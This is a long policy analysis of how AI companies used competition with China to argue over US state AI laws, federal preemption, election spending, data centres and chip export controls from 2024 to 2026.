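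In their own study, they examined the evidence that commenters gave officials in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests concerning AI. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its results against about a hundred comments they had marked by hand. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, while the trade associations that often represent them cited far more law and government material.

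This counts against one theory of influence, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical information, but companies may still persuade by status or in private meetings. OpenAI's filing fits the pattern, with five footnotes, none of them about China, and no source for its prediction that the race would be over. The study could not test effects on policy, because many of the 40 requests had not led to any regulation. It also left out more than 10,000 short comments, most of them from individuals. These included nearly identical letters from people who worked in or for the entertainment industry, accusing OpenAI and Google of wanting special exceptions to copyright law.

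Those individuals get more attention in Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), *Whose Voice Counts?*, which compares the Action Plan comments with the plan itself. Individuals worried about what AI would do to their daily lives, while companies in particular wrote about development and policy. The plan mostly reflected the private sector's priorities. That is good evidence of whose concerns it addressed but weaker evidence that the comments were the reason, because OSTP had asked for ways to help the private sector. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which argues in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening", studied AI consultations in three countries and found that the mix of respondents varied with each government's outreach and consultation design.

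### OpenAI's October 2025 submission

The Action Plan told OSTP to ask which federal regulations held AI back. OSTP (2025) did so in September, and OpenAI (2025) replied on the 27 October deadline. Its reply did not mention copyright or DeepSeek. OpenAI still wanted relief from state laws on frontier-model security for companies that worked with the Commerce Department's centre, but it now welcomed state experiments on child safety and AI education.

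OpenAI's main security claim was now that the United States faced an "electron gap" with China. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, so OpenAI asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. Its own planned sites came to nearly seven gigawatts. It also wanted tax credits for data centres and a strategic reserve of copper and other materials. The shortage of power was real, but the comparison exaggerated it. More than four-fifths of China's new capacity was wind and solar, which produce well below their maximum most of the time. China was also building to meet a demand for electricity that was much larger and faster-growing than America's, and very little of that demand came from AI.

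## State AI laws and federal preemption

OpenAI's campaign for relief from state laws grew out of a dispute over one California bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It also dealt only with catastrophes, such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, to give the bill its full name, a developer would have had to:

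- write a safety and security protocol before it began training a model;
- be able to shut the model down completely;
- hire outside auditors every year;
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Under California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, the state attorney general could have held a developer liable if a model it directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, also lists a new regulatory board (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

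Legislators weakened the bill before the final vote, partly at Anthropic's request. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, the company had asked them to drop both a planned state division for frontier models and penalties for violations that caused no harm or imminent danger. The Center's sister organisation had co-sponsored the bill. On 15 August an Assembly committee passed a version that met many of Anthropic's requests.

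### Two letters about SB 1047

OpenAI and Anthropic each sent a letter about the amended bill on 21 August 2024. Both accepted that the danger of AI-assisted weapons was, at least in theory, a matter for the federal government, but they came to opposite conclusions about what California should do.

OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that federal bodies such as the National Security Council and the new AI Safety Institute had the expertise to handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It argued that states would dilute that expertise by competing for the same few specialists, and that a federal framework would help the country keep its advantage over China. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California if the bill passed. OpenAI accepted state regulation of deepfakes and bias in hiring.

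OpenAI had a good point about expertise, since no state has its own intelligence agencies or weapons laboratory. But SB 1047 left developers to write their own protocols and outside auditors to check them, so California would have needed less expertise than OpenAI implied. Leaving the state would not have helped a company much, because the bill would have applied to any developer that did business there. OpenAI cited President Biden's executive order and a bill to authorize the AI Safety Institute as federal alternatives, but Trump revoked the order five months later and Congress never passed the bill.

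Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. In his press release, archived by Longterm Wiki, he named supporters with more standing on defence than any AI company, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence.

Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It expected that people could seriously misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons in perhaps one to three years, and it doubted that Congress would act in time. California could borrow the federal institute's guidance instead of developing its own. Anthropic also wanted companies to be honest about their safety plans, since nothing stopped them from making misleading statements. It had such a plan,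 so the law would have cost it less than rivals that had none. It worried that the attorney general could go to court before any harm occurred.

Other opponents focused less on who should regulate. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz funded a website, stopsb1047.com, which told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns. Meta said the bill threatened to make the state unfavourable to AI development, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

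Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating the "potential national security implications" of AI, and thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He thus rejected OpenAI's main argument against the bill, but he shared the companies' worry about innovation, and his message opens with the number of leading AI companies in the state.

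### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to the president's budget bill, which the House passed by one vote on 22 May. The ban was much broader than the relief from frontier-model rules that OpenAI had asked for in March. It would have covered state laws on subjects such as political deepfakes and hiring software, which have little to do with weapons or China, and it set no federal rules to replace them.

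Supporters made practical and security arguments for the ban. Two weeks before the vote, Altman told senators he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the ban as part of winning the AI race and said it would help companies develop technology for the military and critical industries.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic used national-security arguments against the ban. In a New York Times article that June, he sympathised with the worry that inconsistent state laws might weaken America against China, but thought AI was changing far too fast for a ten-year freeze. He asked for a federal rule requiring developers to publish how they test for national-security risks, and warned that a ban without one would leave the country with neither state nor federal protection. Lutnick and Amodei both wanted a single national standard, so they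 disagreed mainly about whether to give up state laws before there was one.

Most opponents of preemption relied on arguments other than national security. Republican governors and state attorneys general defended the states' right to legislate, while Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and musicians. These objections were hard to answer by pointing to competition with China, because a law against using a singer's voice without permission does not obviously slow AI research.

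Senate rules also limit what a budget bill may contain, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Blackburn agreed with him on a five-year version that exempted some laws, but she withdrew her support within a day, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once he had lost.

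Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, by attaching the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported the attempt in November. Trump endorsed the plan in a social media post, warning that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Putting the measure in a defence bill suited the security argument, but it did not win enough votes, and negotiators dropped it in December. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called it "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

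### The executive order of 11 December 2025

Trump then acted alone. He signed an order declaring that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that a patchwork of state rules made it harder to win. A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
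- The Commerce Department had to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and could withhold some broadband money from states that had them.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission had to consider whether existing federal law or new federal standards could override state rules.
- White House advisers had to draft a preemption bill for Congress, which was to leave alone state laws on child safety, data-centre construction and the states' own purchases of AI.

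The president accepted the companies' argument, but he lacked the power to give them what they wanted. A lawsuit can take years, and a judge will consider whether a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, not whether it helps China. The order may still have had an effect, since a state that expects a lawsuit or depends on broadband grants has a reason to write a milder law.

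### What the states passed

Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047, exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill. Wiener wrote both bills and built SB 53 around disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger, and must not punish employees who raise concerns. The law does not require a shutdown capability or make developers liable for the harm their models cause. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill.

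In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to let companies meet California's AI requirements by working with federal testers or signing the European Union's code of practice for AI. It compared the state's AI companies to its aerospace firms during the space race. The law, SB 53, has no exemption that broad, but it lets state officials accept a suitable federal standard for incident reports in place of California's own. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, repeating that it would have preferred a federal law but did not expect one soon enough.

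In New York, the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down before signing it that December. The legislature's version would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul removed the prohibition and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Transformer ran headlines saying that she had gutted the bill and that she was trying to turn it into SB 53. She kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, much shorter than California's, and signed the bill after Trump's order despite the threat of a federal lawsuit.

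Illinois adopted an audit requirement that California had dropped. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), identifies SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The legislature gave them until 2028 to prepare.

| Law | Main duties for large developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, annual audits, 72-hour incident reports, possible liability for harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
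| SB 53, California | Published safety framework, 15-day incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety framework, 72-hour incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Similar to the California and New York laws, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The three laws are much more alike than the phrase "patchwork of 50 regimes" suggests. A company that writes one good safety framework has done much of the work of complying with all three, although deadlines differ and audits cost money. The laws also require little beyond what the largest developers had already promised voluntarily, so it is hard to believe they help China much. The national-security argument may be stronger against other state AI laws, which cover many more companies and vary more.

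### Leading the Future and the 2026 campaign

The companies' allies also tried to influence who was elected to write the laws. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with about $100 million. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. The network promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to Transformer. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups that compete over AI policy, lists among the backers' beliefs that regulation helps China and that one federal law should override state laws.

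Anthropic supported the other side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. Critics who describe the campaign as industry against regulators overlook this support. By Gage's count, super PACs that favour stronger rules spent $44.4 million on the election, and those that favour lighter rules spent $27.9 million.

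The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future's strategists said his law would slow America and help China win the AI race, but some of the network's advertisements attacked him over his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June primary, while Public First spent about $15 million for him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not weaken support for such laws in Congress.

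The network's largest expenditure in a competitive general election, $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, also failed. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In October, Altman had already said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the super PACs were changing tactics in response to hostility from voters of both parties.

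### Data centres and Chinese propaganda

Data centres became the public face of the AI industry in 2026, and the race with China became an argument against local opposition to them. The argument was that the country needs computing power to stay ahead of China, so a town that refuses a data centre harms the nation. Some of the industry's allies also blamed China for the refusals. The chief executive of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, wrote that Beijing was "trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves". *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) also cites a report that a group backed by technology executives had paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat.

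There is some evidence of a Chinese role, but not much. Chinese state media had covered the rising energy costs around American data centres, but Samm Sacks of New America told Capelouto that these outlets usually exploit arguments already under way in the United States and were probably "riding that wave". A Gallup survey in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, and high electricity bills are a simpler explanation for that opposition than foreign persuasion.

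In June 2026 OpenAI published a report on China-linked influence operations in American debates about AI. OpenAI is well placed to find such operations because it can see when propagandists use its models. But it also plans to build data centres on a very large scale, so it gains if the public associates criticism of them with Beijing. Proof that an operation exists does not show that many people saw it or that it changed anyone's mind, so Sacks's objection applies to the report as much as to the earlier claims. Disclosing propaganda is still useful, and officials can act against the accounts that spread it without treating residents who worry about their water or electricity as its victims.

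Voters seemed unmoved by the argument. On 3 November they decided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

### What analysts concluded from the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and analysts disagree about how much AI contributed. An NBC exit poll, cited by Gage, found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thought that opposition to data centres helped shape important races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's reading is more cautious, because voters who tick several "major factors" in a poll may have chosen mainly on prices or Trump.

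Some of the election figures are weaker evidence than they look. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 supporters of rapid AI adoption among the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published. But Republicans in Congress mostly favoured data centres, and the whole party had a bad year, so a fair test would compare the losers with Republicans in similar districts who opposed data centres. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) found that in competitive races most of the money that crypto and AI super PACs spent went to losing candidates. More than two-thirds of their $250 million came from the crypto industry, so the total reflects crypto's spending more than AI's.

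The results matter more for what Congress may do. Hashim expects lawmakers to be less afraid of the industry's money and predicts a bill in early 2027 with mandatory testing and narrower preemption. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) are less sure that the party will agree, because many different kinds of Democrat won. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto and hopes this will produce light regulation.

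### Federal legislation at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither preemption nor a general law on frontier models, but the proposals had changed a good deal since the ten-year ban.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override state laws on AI development for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers. Unlike the 2025 ban, the draft would have put federal duties on frontier developers, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with those in state laws. In July the two introduced the frontier-model part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety frameworks and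 independent checks. Obernolte's office presented it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) as a single, risk-based national framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports state laws, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers nowhere to report violations. The House sent the bill to committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no vote on it.

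In the Senate, Thune and Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By mid-September, the senators had not published the text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

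Preemption proposals had therefore come to include more obligations for AI companies. In May 2025 House Republicans proposed preemption without requiring anything in return, and OpenAI had proposed voluntary cooperation in exchange for it. By late 2026 even Republican sponsors were attaching binding duties. Trahan now has more bargaining power, and in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), she argues that Democrats should not wait for the 2028 election to act.

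### The four questions

Most of the companies asked for federal rules, or no rules, in place of state ones. In 2024 they asked for a veto of one bill. In 2025 they asked for relief from all state rules on frontier-model security, and their allies in Congress went further. Anthropic also wanted federal rules, but it supported state laws in the meantime.

AI companies relied on two security claims to argue for preempting state laws. The first was that only federal agencies understand weapons risks well enough to regulate them. That is a fair reason for Congress to pass a law, but a poor reason to block state laws when there is no federal one. The second was that state laws help China by slowing US AI development. OpenAI did not estimate the size of this delay in its 2024 letter. The claim is least convincing for state laws on frontier models, which apply to a few very rich companies and mainly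 require disclosure.

OpenAI favoured federal regulation before it began making its argument about China, but it moved from supporting the compulsory licences Altman proposed in his 2023 testimony to supporting voluntary testing. Andreessen was already citing China as a reason not to regulate in 2023, and Anthropic had raised biological misuse with senators a year before it wrote to Newsom.

The companies got less than they asked for, mainly because the officials they persuaded lacked the power to grant it. Trump accepted the national-security argument but could only order agencies to sue and to withhold grants. Senators could have overridden the states, but enough Republicans cared more about children, musicians and the rights of their own states. Governors had the most direct power over the state bills and used it to soften them. Newsom had rejected the claim that security was none of California's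 business, so he probably preferred a milder law more because of the state's economy than because of China. Economic concerns may also have influenced Hochul, though Trump's order came during her negotiations and could also have affected her decision.

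## Chip export rules: the same argument on both sides

President Trump could not repeal a state law, but he can change chip export rules without a vote in Congress. The Commerce Department already has the power to write and withdraw these rules, so a company that persuades the White House can get what it wants within weeks. Nvidia and Anthropic have both tried. Both argue that America must stay ahead of China in AI, but Nvidia uses this to argue for selling chips to China and Anthropic for withholding them.

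### Why chips are a point of control

A frontier developer needs skilled people, data and computing power. People can emigrate and anyone can copy data, but chips are physical objects that officials can count. Very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI processors, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The processors also need specialised fast memory, which is scarce (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Most of these suppliers use American tools or software, which lets American officials claim authority over factories abroad.

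In August 2022 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia an is-informed letter, a private notice to a single company, saying that it needed an export licence to sell its two best AI processors, the A100 and H100, to China. On 7 October the department issued general rules requiring exporters to get a licence, which officials would normally refuse, to send China advanced chips or the machines for making them. Americans also needed permission to help Chinese factories produce such chips. Officials said that China was using the technology for weapons and surveillance.

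The chip rule set a limit of 4,800 on a performance score, which officials calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The rule applied only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together.

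Nvidia therefore sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 officials dropped the connection test and added limits based on a chip's performance relative to its area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored just below the new limits.

| Nvidia chip | Score | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800, an A100 with slower connections | 4,992 | Free until October 2023 |
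| H800, an H100 with slower connections | about 15,800 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Free until April 2025, allowed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Allowed for approved buyers since December 2025 |

Nvidia broke no rule by redesigning its chips, but each redesign gave Chinese developers chips that officials had meant to keep from them, at least until the next revision of the rules.

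### The AI diffusion rule

By 2024 officials worried about Chinese companies that obtained chips through third countries or rented them in foreign data centres. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended licensing requirements to nearly the whole world.

| Tier | Countries | What buyers could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unlimited chips |
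| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | Small orders without a licence, and a national allowance of about 50,000 H100s up to 2027, with more for approved operators |
| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Effectively none |

An American cloud company could get general permission to build abroad, but it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power at home and could put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. The rule also covered the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models.

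Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would do nothing for American security because it covered hardware already common in gaming computers. Oracle, which rents out computing power, predicted that the rule would hand most of the world's chip market to Chinese companies. Microsoft and Google opposed the limits on cloud providers, and Microsoft warned that middle-tier countries would turn to China. Several of those countries were American allies, and the European Commission complained that the rule divided EU members.

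The diplomatic objection was good, because Poland and Switzerland were unlikely to smuggle chips. The prediction about Chinese suppliers was weaker, at least in the short run. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei could not meet demand in China, so it had few chips to sell to countries like Poland.

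On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It repeated the companies' arguments that the rule would stifle innovation and burden firms, and added that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries. The same day it warned that using Huawei's AI chips could break American export law, a position close to the worldwide ban OpenAI had requested in March. Trump also had his own reason to drop the rule. He was touring the Gulf that week and promoting large chip sales there, which the rule would have hampered.

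### Nvidia's sales to China

The 2023 limits covered computing power but not memory, and the H20's fast memory made it good at generating text. In April 2025 the Trump administration closed this gap with another is-informed letter, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on H20s it could no longer sell. Three months later the administration reversed itself, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump shortly before. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over Chinese rare-earth minerals, so Nvidia's argument was probably not the only cause.

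In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. The deal was also hard to justify as security policy. Paying the US Treasury would not make the H20 any less useful to the Chinese military, and if the chip was not useful to the military, officials had no security reason to demand the money.

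The arrangement raised very little money because Beijing didn't want the chips. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it, partly because Lutnick had said on television that America should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

Trump went further that December and allowed sales of the H200, a chip with more than three times the A100's score, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply conditions. ABC News notes that Trump called the payment a tariff. The chips were to pass through the United States on the way to China, and officials charged the 25 percent on entry under Section 232, the national-security trade law that American chip makers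 had chosen not to use in 1985.

Washington's approval still did not lead to many sales. In July 2026 Kessler told a House committee that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler also pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In August Beijing let in a limited number of H200s under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each buyer had to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. That would let Chinese companies use American chips abroad while Chinese chip makers kept their home market.

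Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. The company left them out of its forecast, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November.

### The case for selling

Huang made a version of Nvidia's argument in 2023, when he told the Financial Times that if China could not buy American chips it would build its own. David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's adviser on AI, made it part of government policy in 2025. It has five steps:

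1. Developers write their software for a particular kind of chip, and changing to another kind is slow and expensive. Most now use Nvidia's software, CUDA.
2. China has a large share of the world's AI developers, about half by Huang's estimate. If they cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will write for Huawei's.
3. Their purchases will pay for Huawei's research, and its chips will improve.
4. Huawei will then sell chips, software and models together to the rest of the world, and other countries will depend on Chinese technology.
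5. American companies will meanwhile lose the revenue that pays for their own research.

On this view, the United States wins if most of the world, including China, runs on American chips. Sacks added that China should get older chips, not the best ones. In response to the military objection, Huang said the Chinese army would not rely on chips that Washington could cut off at any time.

The first step is the strongest, since a large community of programmers does protect Nvidia from competitors. The third is doubtful while Huawei sells nearly everything it can make, because more customers do not help a company that lacks production capacity. The argument also depends on China continuing to buy American chips, but in December 2025 Sacks himself said that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors. Officials worry as much about civilian companies that train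 models on American chips and then supply them to the military as they do about the army itself.

Software companies made a similar argument in the 1990s, saying that export controls only help foreign rivals. But a Swiss firm could rebuild an encryption program from a printed book, while nobody can build an Nvidia H200 chip from a book.

### The case for withholding

The fullest statement of the opposite case is Anthropic's policy paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (14 May 2026). It argues that computing power is the most important ingredient of AI, because developers also need it to run the experiments that lead to better methods. As models do more of that research themselves, a lead in chips should turn into a growing lead in AI. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study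 it cites estimates that with tighter controls America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Anthropic expects "transformative" AI, meaning a data centre full of systems as able as geniuses, to have arrived by 2028, and it describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, Chinese companies sell to few countries outside a narrow group of autocracies, and democracies set the rules for the technology. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing spreads them faster through its economy and army, sells cheap data centres to poorer countries and automates repression at home. Anthropic says the outcome depends on what policymakers do in 2026.

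The safety argument is that a close race tempts companies to release models without enough testing and makes governments afraid to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. When federal testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic also thinks China would negotiate more seriously about safety with a country that was well ahead.

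It made three requests:

- Close the gaps in chip controls by acting against smuggling, the use of foreign data centres and sales of chipmaking equipment, with more money for enforcement.
- Stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones, and make clear in law that this is illegal.
- Promote exports of American AI to the rest of the world.

Nvidia and Anthropic agree on the last request, that other countries should run on American technology, but disagree about whether to include China. Anthropic's paper contains no request for domestic safety rules. In 2023 Amodei wanted America to have a lead so that it could regulate its own companies. By 2026 the purpose of the lead was to give democracies time to set rules for everyone, and the paper does not specify what those rules should be. Anthropic has asked for domestic rules elsewhere, including by supporting SB 53.

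### Jeffrey Ding's criticism

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies how new technologies spread through economies and armies. In an issue of his newsletter ChinAI titled *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compared Anthropic's paper to religious doctrine and questioned seven of its assumptions.

Ding's main objection concerns time. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, but Anthropic's date had since moved to 2028. Ding jokes that the technology is always two years away. The date matters because the downsides of export controls grow slowly, as China builds its own chip industry and suppliers rearrange themselves to avoid American rules. If the decisive period is the next two years, a government can accept those downsides. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, the downsides will have grown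 enough to matter by then, and the benefit may have faded.

Ding thinks the longer period is more likely, because general-purpose technologies have always spread slowly. Armies took decades to absorb electricity, which affected communications and logistics more than weapons. Anthropic says a military could put a new AI capability into the field in weeks, but Ding points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a product and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up its output. A whole economy would have much more to reorganise than that team did.

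Ding doubts that China would adopt AI faster than America, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He rejects the choice between a democratic and an authoritarian system because real products mix the two; the American company Perplexity, for example, has offered its customers a Chinese model. He also doubts that a large lead makes AI safer. He cites a mathematical model of an AI race in which extra competitors sometimes increase the danger and sometimes reduce it, and notes that tighter chip controls make it harder to cooperate with China on safety.

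Ding's objection about time is good, but his joke is weaker. Models have improved very quickly since 2025. Anthropic reports that, with its Mythos Preview model, the makers of Firefox fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of the previous year. An intelligence agency can use a tool that finds software flaws without any reorganisation of the economy, so Ding's history of electricity may fit factories better than hacking. He has the better evidence on most other uses. Anthropic's paper does not consider the downsides of the controls if its date is wrong.

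### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

The export controls probably did hold back Chinese AI companies, though nobody has measured by how much. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that supplying American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse weak results, but these two had little reason to help American officials justify the controls.

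DeepSeek's record supports both sides. The company reported that it trained the model behind R1 on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to get round the 2022 rule. Its engineers wrote software to make up for the chips' slow connections. Critics of the controls conclude that scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient. Supporters reply that the chips were legal when Nvidia sold them, so the episode shows that the rule was badly drawn and is little evidence of how a better one would work. The Financial Times later reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

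Smuggling and legal workarounds make the effect of the controls harder to judge. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia, which is legal because American law controls the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Anthropic treats this as proof that the controls would work if officials enforced them. But that reasoning can explain any result, because people can attribute a Chinese lag to the controls and Chinese progress to loopholes.

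Anthropic's paper also mentions another explanation, that Chinese laboratories have less revenue and investment than American ones. Poorer companies would buy fewer chips even if Nvidia could sell them freely. Separating the two causes requires estimating how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Their willingness to rent chips abroad suggests the number is large.

The effect on China's own chip industry is equally uncertain. Ding and Nvidia fear that the controls speed up its development. Anthropic answers that Beijing began its big chip subsidies years before 2022 and that China still cannot make enough advanced chips. Chinese-made chips led China's market by August 2026, according to James, but Beijing had by then restricted American chips itself. Lifting the American controls would therefore not restore Nvidia's old position.

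### From the GAIN AI Act to the AI OVERWATCH Act

Members of Congress in both parties tried to restrict Nvidia's chip exports despite White House support for the company. In 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. Microsoft and Amazon supported it, while Nvidia said it would restrict competition worldwide. Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got the measure removed in December, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

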